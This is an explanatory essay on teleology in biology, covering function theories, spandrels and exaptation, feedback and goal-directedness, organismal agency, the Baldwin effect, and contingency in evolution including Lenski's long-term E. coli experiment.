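Garson replied in *What are Functions Good For?* (2022) that critics misrepresent what functions are supposed to explain. Elsewhere he says that a selected effect is only part of the causal explanation of why a trait is present. In *Function in the Light of Frequency-Dependent Selection* (2022), Okasha makes a similar point with an imaginary case in which red-headed finches drive out all the others. Their aggression would have the same function as in the real world but a different history. Although we cannot work out the history from the function,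 we can work out the function from the history, which Okasha thinks is enough to make functions objective without a designer. He adds that even in the simplest cases, a full explanation also needs the trait's genetic basis and the available alternatives.

Christie and colleagues also imagine a few black-headed birds invading a population in which every bird is red-headed. Red-headed birds then decline until the two types balance, so selection never made red heads more common. Okasha answers that selection still keeps red-headed birds in the population at that balance, because they win nesting holes. This is a good reply if selection that maintains a trait counts as well as selection that spreads it.

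Okasha's defence works best when a population settles at a stable mixture. He concedes that the theory has more trouble when the population doesn't settle, as when zebras and flies evolve in cycles in response to each other and stripes increase bites about half the time. He also sees a difficulty when each animal inherits a probability of fighting. Selection acts on the probability, but an animal gains or loses only from particular fights, so it is unclear whether the probability or the fighting has the function.

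Dewey, in *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.'s Objection*, asks why we should single out selected effects if other factors are equally necessary to the explanation. One possible answer is that winning a nesting hole is something the trait does, whereas the proportion of rivals is a fact about the population. This is a reason to call winning a nesting hole the trait's function, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim that a trait's function explains why the trait exists. It also doesn't settle how much selection a function requires. Kingsbury holds that any amount is enough, so a trait that survived mostly by luck would still have a function if selection had helped it slightly.

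### Traits that are not for anything

Many features of organisms have no function on the selected-effect theory. Blood is red because of the chemistry of haemoglobin, and nothing suggests that selection favoured the colour. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin argued in 1979 that biologists too often overlooked this possibility. Their example came from St Mark's Basilica in Venice, where a dome rests on rounded arches. They called the tapering triangular spaces between the arches spandrels. These spaces are a by-product of putting a dome on arches, but the mosaics in them fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had made the spaces to hold them.

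Gould and Lewontin named their opponents' approach after Dr Pangloss, the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who teaches that noses exist to support spectacles. They objected to dividing an organism into separate traits, inventing a use for each, and inventing another whenever the first failed. A trait may instead have spread by chance or come from the way the body grows. They suggested that the human chin results from the growth of different parts of the jaw and may never have been selected for.

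Daniel Dennett later objected that builders could have filled the corners under the dome in other ways, so their shape was partly a choice. He may be right about the architecture, but this does not show that every useful feature of an organism arose for its use. Comparing related species can provide evidence of whether a feature existed before its use. A snail's shell grows as a tube coiled around an axis, which often leaves a hollow down the middle. A few species keep their eggs there. Many more have the hollow but do not use it, and Gould argued from the snails' family tree that the hollow came before the egg-keeping.

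In 1982 Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the word "exaptation" for a feature that is useful now but that selection did not shape for its present use. The feature may have had an earlier function, as feathers did before flight, or none, like the snail's hollow. They preferred the word to the older term "pre-adaptation", which suggested that the feature had developed in preparation for its later role. Darwin had given another example in the *Origin*. The gaps between the skull bones of a young mammal help it through the birth canal, but young birds and reptiles, which only have to get out of a broken egg, have them too.

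Gould and Vrba said that adaptations have functions, while exaptations have only effects. But on the recent-history version of the selected-effect theory, the snail's hollow acquires the function of protecting eggs once selection begins to preserve it because it protects them. Both sides can accept the same history of the shell, so their disagreement is partly over words. Both must also reject inferring a trait's origin from its present usefulness, since the same reasoning would imply that the arches were built for the sake of the mosaics.

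### Traits that always occur together

Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini made a more radical objection in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). Hearts that pump also make a noise, so the ancestors with pumping hearts were the same animals as those with noisy hearts. How, then, could selection have favoured hearts for pumping rather than for making a noise? A breeder could select for pumping alone by intending to. A law of nature might also provide the distinction, but Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini argued that there are no general laws about which traits selection favours, because this depends too much on circumstances. If they are right, there are no facts about what selection favoured a trait *for*, and the selected-effect theory fails.

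Sober had already used a toy to illustrate the distinction without involving a mind. The toy contains balls of different sizes and a series of sieves. Only the smallest balls can pass through every sieve to the bottom, and all of them are green. The sieves therefore select green balls, but they select them for being small, since a small red ball would have passed through just as easily.

Pumping and noise also have different effects in the body, since only pumping carries oxygen to the tissues. Surgeons in Houston separated the two in 2011, when they replaced a dying man's heart with two pumps that moved his blood in a continuous stream. He lived for several weeks without a heartbeat. We can conclude from ordinary physiology, without a general law of selection, that pumping was what kept his ancestors alive.

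Biologists can also separate traits that occur together in nature. In 2019 Tim Caro and colleagues put striped, black and white coats on horses. Far fewer flies landed on the striped coats, but the horses' uncovered heads attracted flies equally whichever coat the horses wore. Reproduction can also separate traits. A harmless gene may spread because it lies near a useful one on the same chromosome, but the two are sometimes inherited separately, and the harmless gene then no longer benefits from the useful one. Without such evidence, biologists may not know which trait selection favoured, even though it may have favoured only one.

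The objection is stronger when two descriptions apply to the same event. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, and in its pond nearly all of these are flies. When an ancestor caught a fly, it caught a small, dark, moving thing in the same act, so no experiment on the ancestors could have separated the two as causes. This does little harm to the theory as an account of organs, since the tongue still has the function of catching prey. It matters more to philosophers who use functions to work out what a signal in the frog's brain represents. Millikan says the signal represents food, while Neander says it represents something small, dark and moving.

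## Can something pursue a goal without intending to?

A frog's tongue has the function of catching prey, but the frog itself pursues the flies. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, draws the same distinction between function and goal with a stag's antlers. It makes sense to ask what the antlers are for, but not what their goal is, because goals belong to activities and the systems that carry them out.

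A behaviour's function can differ from its goal. Larry Wright, who proposed the two-clause formula for functions, gave the example of plankton, which rise and sink each day. When experimenters change the lighting, the plankton move in a way that keeps the brightness around them roughly constant, so constant brightness seems to be their goal. Wright thought the function of the movement was to keep their oxygen supply steady. Okasha thinks it is more likely to be avoiding predators, but on either view selection favoured the behaviour for an effect that the plankton do not track.

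People pursue goals by intending to reach them. Plankton presumably intend nothing, so if they really have a goal, we need a different explanation of what it means to have a goal.

### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful systems as ones that reduce the gap between how things are and some other state.

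Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called behaviour purposeful if we may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. They admitted that this definition was vague. A clock has a use but is not purposeful in this sense, because its hands do not move towards any final condition. Nor is a gun, because although someone can aim it at a target, it will fire just as well at random. A torpedo that steers by signals from a ship is purposeful, because heading for the ship is part of how it works. They reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which a system uses its remaining error to correct what it does next.

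A thermostat shows how such correction works. Suppose it controls a unit that can heat or cool a room, its setting is 20°C, and each minute it changes the temperature by half the gap it measures. Someone leaves the door open on a cold day, and the room cools to 16°C before they shut it. The gap is 4 degrees, so the unit adds 2 degrees in the first minute, 1 in the second, and half a degree in the third. After five minutes the room is at about 19.9°C. A heater on a timer would have run for the same length of time whether the room was at 16°C or 30°C.

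If k is the fraction of the gap that the unit corrects each minute, then

new gap = (1 − k) × old gap

The gap shrinks if k is between 0 and 2. Above 2, each correction overshoots by more than the original error:

| Minute | Temperature with k = 0.5 | Temperature with k = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16°C | 16°C |
| 1 | 18°C | 26°C |
| 2 | 19°C | 11°C |
| 3 | 19.5°C | 33.5°C |

Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in deliberate movements.

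In the thermostat example, the temperature in one minute determines the heating in the next, so the cause comes before the effect. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought scientists had discredited teleology mainly because they took it to mean that a later event causes an earlier one, and had then needlessly discarded purpose too.

The thermostat does not quite fit their definition, however. The torpedo receives signals from its target, but 20°C emits no signal, so the thermostat compares the room's temperature with a setting inside itself. This difference matters when a goal is missing.

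### The marble in the bowl

Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), and later the philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to describe what goal-directed people, organs and machines have in common. One of Nagel's examples was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90%. If there is too much water, the kidneys remove more, and if there is too little, water enters the blood from other tissues. Such a system shows persistence, because it compensates for disturbances, and plasticity, because it can reach the same state from different starting points and by different routes.

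A marble in a bowl seems to pass both tests. It rolls back when pushed up the side, and it ends at the bottom wherever on the rim we release it. To exclude such cases, Sommerhoff and Nagel added that the variables must be independent of each other. In the bowl, the laws of mechanics fix the returning force once the marble's position is given. If the bowl's curve has a radius of 20 cm, the force is about a twentieth of the marble's weight at 1 cm from the centre and about a tenth at 2 cm. By contrast, a heater in a room at 16°C could be on or off, and its state depends on the temperature only because a thermostat connects them.

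Okasha calls this third condition "somewhat obscure", and it is hard to say what to hold fixed when applying it. Once someone has wired up the thermostat, the temperature determines the heating as strictly as the marble's position determines the force on it. A differently shaped bowl would also push the marble differently. A defender of Nagel can answer that we can disconnect the thermostat and leave a working heater, whereas the bowl has no separate part that does the correcting. But this answer relies on how the system works inside, and Nagel wanted to recognise goals from behaviour.

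### The cat at the empty mousehole

The philosopher Richard Taylor, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), praised the feedback account as original but thought it failed to capture purpose. He objected that the general definition includes too much, since everything ends up in some relation to something else. For example, a clock that stops just as a train arrives has reached a definite relation in time to the train. Requiring negative feedback excludes the clock but does not answer Taylor's other objection, that people pursue things that do not exist. Someone looking for the philosopher's stone receives no signals from it. Taylor concluded that purposeful behaviour requires a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help bring it about.

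Rosenblueth and Wiener replied with the example of a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if sensors and controls, rather than a driver, steered it. Perhaps it would make very little difference, but in this example the man the car is pursuing is actually present.

In 1959, Israel Scheffler gave the example of a cat crouching beside a mousehole with no mouse in it. The cat is waiting for a mouse, although no mouse is guiding its behaviour. We cannot identify this goal just from what the cat would do in other circumstances, because that behaviour fits several goals. The cat would pounce if a mouse came out, but it would also go to a bowl of cream if one appeared, and it is not waiting for cream.

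Tugby (2024) points out that philosophers had similar trouble defining dispositions such as fragility by what would happen in other circumstances. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, though it would not break if dropped. Likewise, a nervous cat may be waiting for a mouse even if the noise of one coming out would frighten the cat away.

A missing goal is less puzzling if the system has an internal setting. A thermostat connected to a broken heater is still set to 20°C, even if the room never reaches it. The cat's equivalent would be something in its brain that represents a mouse. Okasha gives the example of a salmon swimming towards the stream where it hatched, which has since dried up. He concludes that if goal-directed processes really have something in common, we should look for it inside them. He thinks the best candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to bring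 about the behaviour. Such a state need not be conscious. It is less clear that anything in a tadpole represents the adult frog.

### Teleonomy and the division of labour

In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh recalled that biologists had been willing to say that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but not that it came ashore *to* lay its eggs. They worried that the second statement implied that the eggs were a cause of the journey. In a passage quoted by Hennig (2011), Pittendrigh suggested calling end-directed systems "teleonomic", so that biologists could recognise that these systems were directed toward ends without accepting Aristotle's ends as causes that make things happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the feedback account of purpose inspired him to coin the term.

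The new word described goal-directed organisation but did not explain it. Ernst Mayr explained it as a process that has an endpoint and follows a programme that already exists when the process begins. He had mainly genetic programmes in mind, though he thought learning could modify some of them. On this account, the salmon can head for a stream that no longer exists because the programme was there before the journey. Mayr thought feedback made such processes more precise but did not make them goal-directed.

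Nagel objected that the knee reflex follows a programme without seeming to pursue a goal. He also objected that we judge what an animal is aiming at without seeing its programme. Okasha finds this second objection weak, because what makes a process goal-directed may differ from how we recognise it. Okasha's own objection is that genes do not work much like a fixed list of instructions, because their activity depends on signals from the cell and its surroundings.

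The biochemist Jacques Monod looked for particular mechanisms instead. When a bacterium has plenty of the amino acid isoleucine, for example, the isoleucine attaches to the first enzyme in the chain of reactions that produces it and slows the whole chain down. As the supply falls, production rises again. This feedback is a chemical version of the thermostat, and it explains how the cell keeps its supply steady. Monod used natural selection to explain why cells have such mechanisms.

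On this view, an organism can pursue goals even though evolution, which produced it, has none. The enzyme responds to how much isoleucine there is, but natural selection has no target of its own. Bacteria with the mechanism leave more descendants than bacteria that waste energy making isoleucine they don't need.

### Are goals real or only convenient?

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. We can take the physical stance and calculate what its circuits will do, or take the design stance and predict its moves from its program, assuming it works as designed. Usually it is easiest to predict its moves from its goals, which Dennett called taking the intentional stance. We treat the computer as if it knows the rules and wants to win, then work out what a sensible player would do. Dennett was willing to apply the intentional stance even to a thermostat,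 though it adds little there because the design stance is simple enough.

Dennett held that if the intentional stance reliably predicts a system's behaviour, there is no further question of whether the system *really* has beliefs and desires. He thought the stance picks out real patterns, so goals are more than a convenient fiction. He imagined Martians who can predict the movement of every particle in a stockbroker's body. They could foresee exactly how his fingers will move as he dials to order 500 shares, but they would miss that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

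The intentional stance can still give the wrong explanation. *Portia* spiders hunt other spiders and will take a long detour even if they lose sight of their prey. They first seem to scan the ground, as if planning a route. But as Okasha reports, experiments suggest that the spider follows a simple rule, turning according to whether it sees horizontal lines. Someone who assumed a plan would predict the usual detour correctly but misunderstand how the spider made it. Dennett could reply that the prediction would fail if experimenters rearranged the lines, so using the stance can reveal its limits.

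The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a test of whether animals that seem to have a goal in mind really do. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and an experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness. The rat should press less if it was pressing to get the food, but will carry on if it was pressing out of habit. Dickinson also required the animal to be sensitive to whether its action causes the reward, and argued that rats meet both conditions. Okasha considers the second condition too strict, but he accepts that some animals probably do act on inner representations of goals. He allows that Dennett may be right that no sharp boundary separates real from "as if" goals, but adds that there can still be clear cases of each.

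### Is the organism the agent, or selection?

Evolutionary biologists often describe animals as if they reason. They may say that a female rat kills her malformed young because she knows they will not survive and does not want to waste resources on them. They mean that selection favoured the behaviour, not that the rat reasons this way. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha distinguished this way of speaking from treating natural selection itself as the agent, as when biologists write that Mother Nature chose one design over another.

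Okasha thinks it can be useful to treat the organism as an agent because most of its traits contribute to one result, its fitness. He calls this "unity of purpose", and it sometimes breaks down. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. This helps the fluke, which has to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle. In the fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males have an X chromosome that destroys the sperm carrying a Y chromosome. The X chromosome reaches more offspring, but the male produces far less sperm. A biologist who assumed that everything the ant or the fly does serves its own fitness would not understand either case.

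Treating selection as the agent is more misleading. Selection can lead to defectors replacing cooperators, which an agent trying to make the population fitter would not allow. The metaphor is harmless as shorthand for differences in reproduction, but it suggests an aim that selection does not have.

Some philosophers and biologists believe that organisms are literally agents. In *Organisms, Agency, and Evolution* (2015), Denis Walsh argued for "Situated Darwinism", the view that organisms are goal-directed and that evolution results partly from how they respond to their conditions. A review, *Forces, friction and fractionation*, describes his account as impressive and as a useful corrective to the idea that biology is only about genes. Sultan, Walsh and their co-authors (2021) claim that selection on random mutations cannot by itself explain novelties such as the vertebrate eye or the insect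 wing, and that organisms' capacity to respond helps to explain them. Evolutionary biologists need to explain where useful variation comes from, but research on how genes and cells build an eye may explain this without mentioning agency.

Many contributors to *Evolution "On Purpose"* (2023), a collection edited by Peter Corning and several colleagues, argue that the purposeful behaviour of living things has influenced the course of evolution. In his chapter, *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha questions whether goal-directed processes form a single natural class.

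DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, reject the idea that all organisms have a capacity for agency that neither physiological mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They recognise two kinds of goal-directedness. One is adaptation, which selection explains, and the other depends on mental representations, which only some animals have. Beyond these, they see nothing common to yeast, ferns and mammals that a concept of agency would explain. They argue that persistence and plasticity do not identify goal-directedness, because animals also tend towards death from many starting points, and nobody thinks death is their goal.

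They also think we cannot tell what is good for an organism just by looking. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus* mate so frantically that they bleed internally and die soon after the breeding season. This looks self-destructive, but we can only find out whether it is adaptive by counting offspring. They do not accept the argument that, because evolution is gradual, agency must have existed to a lesser degree in simple ancestors. They say the same reasoning would imply that the wingless ancestors of birds could already fly a little.

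In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball agrees that such bold claims would need strong proof but says that DiFrisco and Gawne "have tilted at a broad target". Their criticism does not apply to people who use "agent" only for an organism that regulates itself by ordinary mechanisms. DiFrisco still has concerns about this usage, partly because of the word itself. He told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept, and that applying it to all of biology risks attributing a hidden self-awareness to every living thing.

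Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, offer a more cautious test. They ask what would happen to something if it were moved elsewhere in its normal environment. Most organisms would survive and reproduce, as would a honeybee colony, so these are candidates for having goals. A gene or a liver would fail unless it were put back in the right position. Some stretches of DNA pass the test within a cell, because they encode the proteins that copy them to new places in the genome. Bourrat and Barron treat whether talk of goals improves an explanation as a separate question. Their test helps to decide which things maintain themselves, but maintaining oneself may not be the same as pursuing a goal. A worker honeybee cannot found a colony or live long alone, yet her search for nectar looks like a clear case of goal-directed behaviour.

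### Guidance from outside

Daniel McShea and Gunnar Babcock look for goal-directedness outside the thing that has the goal. In their field theory, a larger structure surrounds an object and directs it almost wherever it wanders. *Field goals* (2022) gives the example of a sunflower whose head follows the sun. The sun's rays form the field, and without them the head would have no direction to turn in. In an embryo, chemical gradients guide the cells within them. McShea's summary for Duke University stresses that the guidance comes from something large in space, not from a goal in the future.

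Field theory explains the sunflower and the torpedo well but has more trouble with the cat at an empty mousehole, since no mouse is there to guide it. Its supporters can appeal to lingering scent, or to fields within the cat. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) argue that agents have fields inside them, and that agency increases with the number of these fields and how deeply they are nested. This brings back the internal structure that the cat's behavior seemed to require, but allows it to vary by degree.

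The theory also counts the marble as goal-directed, because gravity and the bowl direct it to the same place from many starting points. McShea and Babcock, in *Elusive but everywhere*, include even falling rocks. García-Valdecasas (2025), in *Living systems are targeted*, objects that this makes too many physical processes teleological. He separates "terminal" processes, which run towards greater disorder, from "targeted" ones, which use that tendency to keep a system away from disorder. A cup of coffee cooling to room temperature is a terminal process. Targeted processes sustain a mouse in the same room, which burns food to stay warm and to maintain the body that finds the food.

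McShea and Babcock question such sharp divisions between the living and the non-living, so they need not regard the marble as a counterexample. But by including it they lose the contrast that Sommerhoff and Nagel wanted to explain. García-Valdecasas's distinction restores that contrast for organisms but makes the thermostat hard to classify, since it corrects errors but does nothing to keep itself in existence. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) make a related point in *A Matter of Time*. Flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all behave in a stable way, but they differ in where the standard comes from. A thermostat has a derived purpose, which it has only because a maker or user gave it, whereas a cell's activities help to maintain the cell itself.

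### How behaviour can steer selection

Both sides in the dispute over agency can accept that what animals do affects how they evolve. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin described one way this happens, and the zoologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan and the palaeontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn proposed much the same idea that year. If the usual food of some island birds runs out, a few birds may learn to pull insects from under bark. Their chicks do not inherit what they learned, but among birds that feed this way, a slightly longer beak and an inborn tendency to peck at bark are now advantages. After many generations, the birds may have long beaks and peck at bark without having to learn it.

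The Baldwin effect, in its strict sense, is this replacement of a learned behaviour by an inborn one. Biologists also use the term more loosely for any case in which behaviour changes what selection favours, as with the longer beak. In both cases the birds are pursuing insects, not longer beaks for their descendants. Their behaviour makes mutations that lengthen the beak useful when they arise, but no more likely to arise.

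Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan showed in a 1987 computer simulation how learning can help selection find a solution. Each simulated organism had twenty switches, and only one of the roughly one million possible combinations was useful. Without learning, an organism with nineteen correct switches did no better than one with none. Hinton and Nowlan therefore left about half the switches undecided at birth and let each organism try up to 1,000 random settings for them during its life. An organism born with ten correct switches and ten undecided ones had 1,024 combinations to search. With fifteen correct and five undecided, it had only 32, so it usually succeeded sooner and left more offspring. Correct inborn settings spread, and incorrect ones almost disappeared within a few dozen generations. Many switches stayed undecided, because organisms that could learn the remaining settings quickly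 gained little from inheriting more correct ones.

As in Dawkins's weasel program, the simulation had a single right answer fixed in advance, but its organisms benefited only from finding that answer, not from getting close to it. Learning can also slow the evolution of an inborn behaviour. If every bird can learn to search bark in a morning, a chick born knowing how has little advantage. In fruit fly experiments published in 2004, Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki selected for a preference about where to lay eggs. The opportunity to learn sped up the evolution of an inborn preference for orange but slowed the evolution of one for pineapple.

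## Is evolution heading anywhere?

People who say evolution is heading somewhere may be making any of three claims. They may mean only that there are trends. For example, the largest animals alive today are far larger than any that lived 600 million years ago. They may mean that some outcomes were likely, so that eyes or intelligence would probably have evolved even if history had gone differently. Or they may mean that evolution aims at an outcome, and that earlier steps happen because they lead to it. The first two claims can be true without the third, just as water runs down to the sea without aiming to get there.

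### Theories of inherent direction

In 1809 the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck argued that evolution tends towards greater complexity, because the movement of fluids through living bodies makes them more complex over the generations. He held that simple organisms still exist because new ones keep arising from lifeless matter. He used the inheritance of acquired characteristics, the idea he is now remembered for, to explain why complexity increased irregularly. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer argued in 1857 that everything, including stars, societies and languages, develops from uniformity towards variety because every cause has more than one effect. That doesn't imply that the effects are improvements.

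Around 1900 many palaeontologists favoured orthogenesis, the theory that lineages change in a fixed direction for internal reasons, even when the change harms them. A popular example was the Irish elk, an extinct deer whose antlers could span more than three metres. The antlers had supposedly grown larger over generations until they doomed the species. Stephen Jay Gould measured skulls and antlers in 1974 and found that the antlers were about the size expected for so large a deer, because larger deer species have disproportionately large antlers. He thought the males used them for display, in which case selection could have favoured them.

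In *Creative Evolution* (1907), the French philosopher Henri Bergson attributed evolution to an *élan vital*, a creative impulse shared by all living things. He rejected both mechanism and a fixed plan because he thought either would settle the future in advance. One of his main examples was the eye, which has a lens and a retina in both scallops and vertebrates, though their lineages separated before either had such an eye. The biologist Julian Huxley replied that an *élan vital* explains life no better than an *élan locomotif* would explain a railway engine.

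Darwin rejected inner tendencies of this kind but was less consistent about progress. He once wrote a reminder to himself in the margin of a book never to use the words "higher" and "lower". Yet near the end of the *Origin* he wrote that "all corporeal and mental endowments will tend to progress towards perfection", because selection works for the good of each being. In the sixth edition he added that natural selection "does not necessarily include progressive development". In December 1872 he told the American palaeontologist Alpheus Hyatt he was convinced that "no innate tendency to progressive development exists". Hyatt had described series of ammonites, extinct shelled relatives of squid, whose last species seemed to degenerate. Darwin suggested that more successful competitors had been driving these species to extinction, and that they had adapted to simpler conditions.

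Darwin expected later species to beat earlier ones in competition, which is a kind of progress. But this progress depends on an organism's rivals and surroundings, and it can reverse when they change.

### A random walk with a wall

A trend can also arise when nothing favours it. In *Full House* (1996), Gould described a drunkard who staggers at random along a pavement with a wall on one side and a gutter on the other. He cannot pass through the wall, so he eventually falls into the gutter, although he was never heading for it. The wall stands for the least complexity that a living thing can have. Life began near that minimum, so it could spread only towards greater complexity.

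A simple model makes the argument precise. Suppose every lineage starts with a complexity of 0, and we toss a fair coin for it at each step. Heads moves it up by one and tails moves it down by one, except that a lineage at 0 stays there on tails. Four tosses can come out in 16 equally likely ways. Six of them leave the lineage at 0, four at 1, four at 2, one at 3 and one at 4. The average has risen to about 1.2 without any bias in the coin. With 1,000 lineages, we should expect roughly these results:

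| Steps | Lineages at 0 | Average complexity | Typical highest complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 375 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 100 | 80 | 7.5 | 34 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 79 | 340 |

The average grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps, so growing tenfold takes about a hundred times as many steps. No value ever becomes more common than 0. Gould likewise stressed that bacteria are still the most common form of life, however complex other organisms have become.

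In the model of passive spread, a lineage away from the wall is as likely to become simpler as more complex, so biologists can test for a driven trend by checking whether descendants tend to be more complex than their ancestors. Daniel McShea made this comparison for mammals' backbones in 1993 and found no bias towards greater complexity. For body size, however, John Alroy reported in 1998 that new species of North American fossil mammals were on average about 9% larger than older species in the same genus.

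Researchers can turn selection off in a simulation. *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011) compared parallel runs of a computer world whose inhabitants had simulated nervous systems. Selection operated in some runs and not in others, while the other population statistics stayed the same. Selection drove neural complexity up in some circumstances but kept it stable in others, so there is no single answer to whether trends are passive or driven.

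*The “Drunkard’s Walk” Theory of Complexity* criticises Gould for treating the overall course of evolution as essentially random and denying that selection produces complexity. His statistical argument doesn't depend on such a strong claim. Selection could cause every step, adding parts in one lineage and removing them in a parasitic one, and the overall pattern could still look like a random walk. *Beware of Stephen J. Gould* accuses him of dishonestly portraying other biologists as naive believers in progress, but even if that is fair, it doesn't affect the statistical argument.

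### Replaying the tape of life

Gould also argued that the particular outcomes of evolution were unlikely. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he imagined rewinding the tape of life and letting it run again. He thought the result would be "radically different from the road actually taken", and doubted that anything like humans would evolve again in a million replays.

Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, point out that Gould described two experiments. In one, evolution restarts from identical conditions, so any difference in the result comes from chance events such as mutations. In the other, some small detail is changed at the start to test how much the outcome depends on it. An outcome is contingent, as the term is used here, if it depends on a history that did not have to happen.

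The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris reached the opposite conclusion to Gould's, arguing that evolution can take many routes but leads to only a few outcomes. His evidence is convergence, the independent evolution of similar traits, as in the camera-like eyes of octopuses and vertebrates. In *Evolution* (2010) he added the example of the flagellum, whose rotary motor evolved separately in bacteria and in archaea, another ancient group of single-celled organisms.

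*Replaying Evolution* (Blount, 2017) describes the well-studied anole lizards of Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. Anoles that run on the ground have long legs and small toe pads, while those that live on twigs have short legs and tails. Jonathan Losos and his colleagues showed in 1998 that the twig lizards of one island are almost never closely related to those of another. A twig lizard's nearest relatives are usually lizards of other types on the same island, so the types must have evolved separately on each island.

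Anoles start with similar bodies and genes, however, and Blount and colleagues conclude that convergence becomes less likely as lineages grow more distantly related. Woodpeckers dig grubs out of wood with their beaks, while the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, uses its teeth and a long, thin finger. Lists of convergences can also mislead, because they leave out lineages that faced similar conditions and evolved differently. Human-like intelligence has evolved only once on Earth, so the argument that it is likely to evolve has to rest on partial parallels such as the large brains of dolphins.

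Sharks and dolphins are both streamlined because water slows them down, and at each stage a smoother body helped the animals that had it. Such convergence is evidence that some outcomes are likely. It resembles the plasticity that Ernest Nagel thought characteristic of goal-directed systems, since different starting points lead to the same result, but it is not evidence that evolution aims at that result.

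### Twelve populations of bacteria

Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, ran a small version of Gould's experiment. They used bacteria from a project that Lenski began in 1988 with twelve identical populations of *E. coli*. Every day, researchers transfer 1% of each population to fresh broth containing a little glucose. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven generations. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze samples that they can later revive. All twelve populations came to grow faster and have larger cells, and many of the same genes mutated. Half also developed faults in DNA repair that raised their mutation rates.

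The broth also contains citrate, which helps the bacteria take up iron. *E. coli* cannot normally feed on citrate when oxygen is present, because it does not make the protein that would bring citrate into the cell. In January 2003, after more than 33,000 generations, one flask became much cloudier than the others because its bacteria had started to eat the citrate. Zachary Blount searched the frozen samples and found that citrate users made up 0.5% of the population at generation 31,500, as National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution* reports. Their share rose to 19% over the next thousand generations, then fell almost to nothing before they took over.

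This population might have had a lucky mutation that could have occurred in any of the twelve at any time, or earlier mutations might have made citrate use easier to evolve. To find out, the researchers restarted evolution from frozen cells of different ages. If it was only luck, old and recent cells should have had the same chance of success. The Panda's Thumb's *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (2008) reports that no citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestral type, or among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 clones of the first 15,000 generations. In all, Blount tested more than 40 trillion cells and saw the ability evolve again 17 times, always from cells of generation 20,000 or later.

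Researchers have since worked out much of the history. Some of the bacteria leaked acetate as they ate glucose, and others evolved to feed on the acetate. This changed their metabolism in a way that happened to help them use citrate too. A later mutation duplicated a stretch of DNA, leaving the two copies side by side, which put the gene for the citrate transporter under the control of a switch that works when oxygen is present. Without one of the earlier acetate mutations, taking in citrate would have harmed the cell.

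Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that citrate use would have been slightly beneficial to the original ancestor, but bacteria that were rapidly getting better at using glucose would have outcompeted any early citrate users. Adaptation to glucose then made citrate use harmful, and further mutations made it slightly beneficial again. By then, gains in glucose use had become smaller, so weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve.

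Such histories matter because the effect of one mutation can depend on others. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* notes that if mutations affected fitness independently, later changes would not depend on earlier ones. Joseph Thornton's group, which also studied the yeast pump, found a natural example in a receptor that responds to the hormone cortisol. More than 400 million years ago, its ancestor responded to several hormones. Five mutations made it respond to cortisol alone, but when the researchers put only those five into the older protein, it stopped responding to hormones altogether. It needed other mutations first, and these had no effect on its sensitivity by themselves, so selection cannot have kept them for the sake of the later change.

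### The faster route to citrate

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, obtained citrate users much sooner than Lenski's experiment had. They gave the bacteria citrate as their only food, or added a little glucose or glycerol and moved them to fresh broth every week instead of every day. They isolated 46 independent mutants. The first mutations appeared within as few as 12 generations, and mutations that improved the ability within 100. The researchers concluded that citrate use had been rare in Lenski's experiment because of its conditions.

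Extra copies of the transporter gene may help in the same way as the extra gene copies in Maisnier-Patin and Roth's explanation of the lactose mutants. Cells with extra copies can multiply during a long period with little food until a rarer mutation switches the gene on. In Lenski's experiment, the fresh glucose added every day may cancel this advantage.

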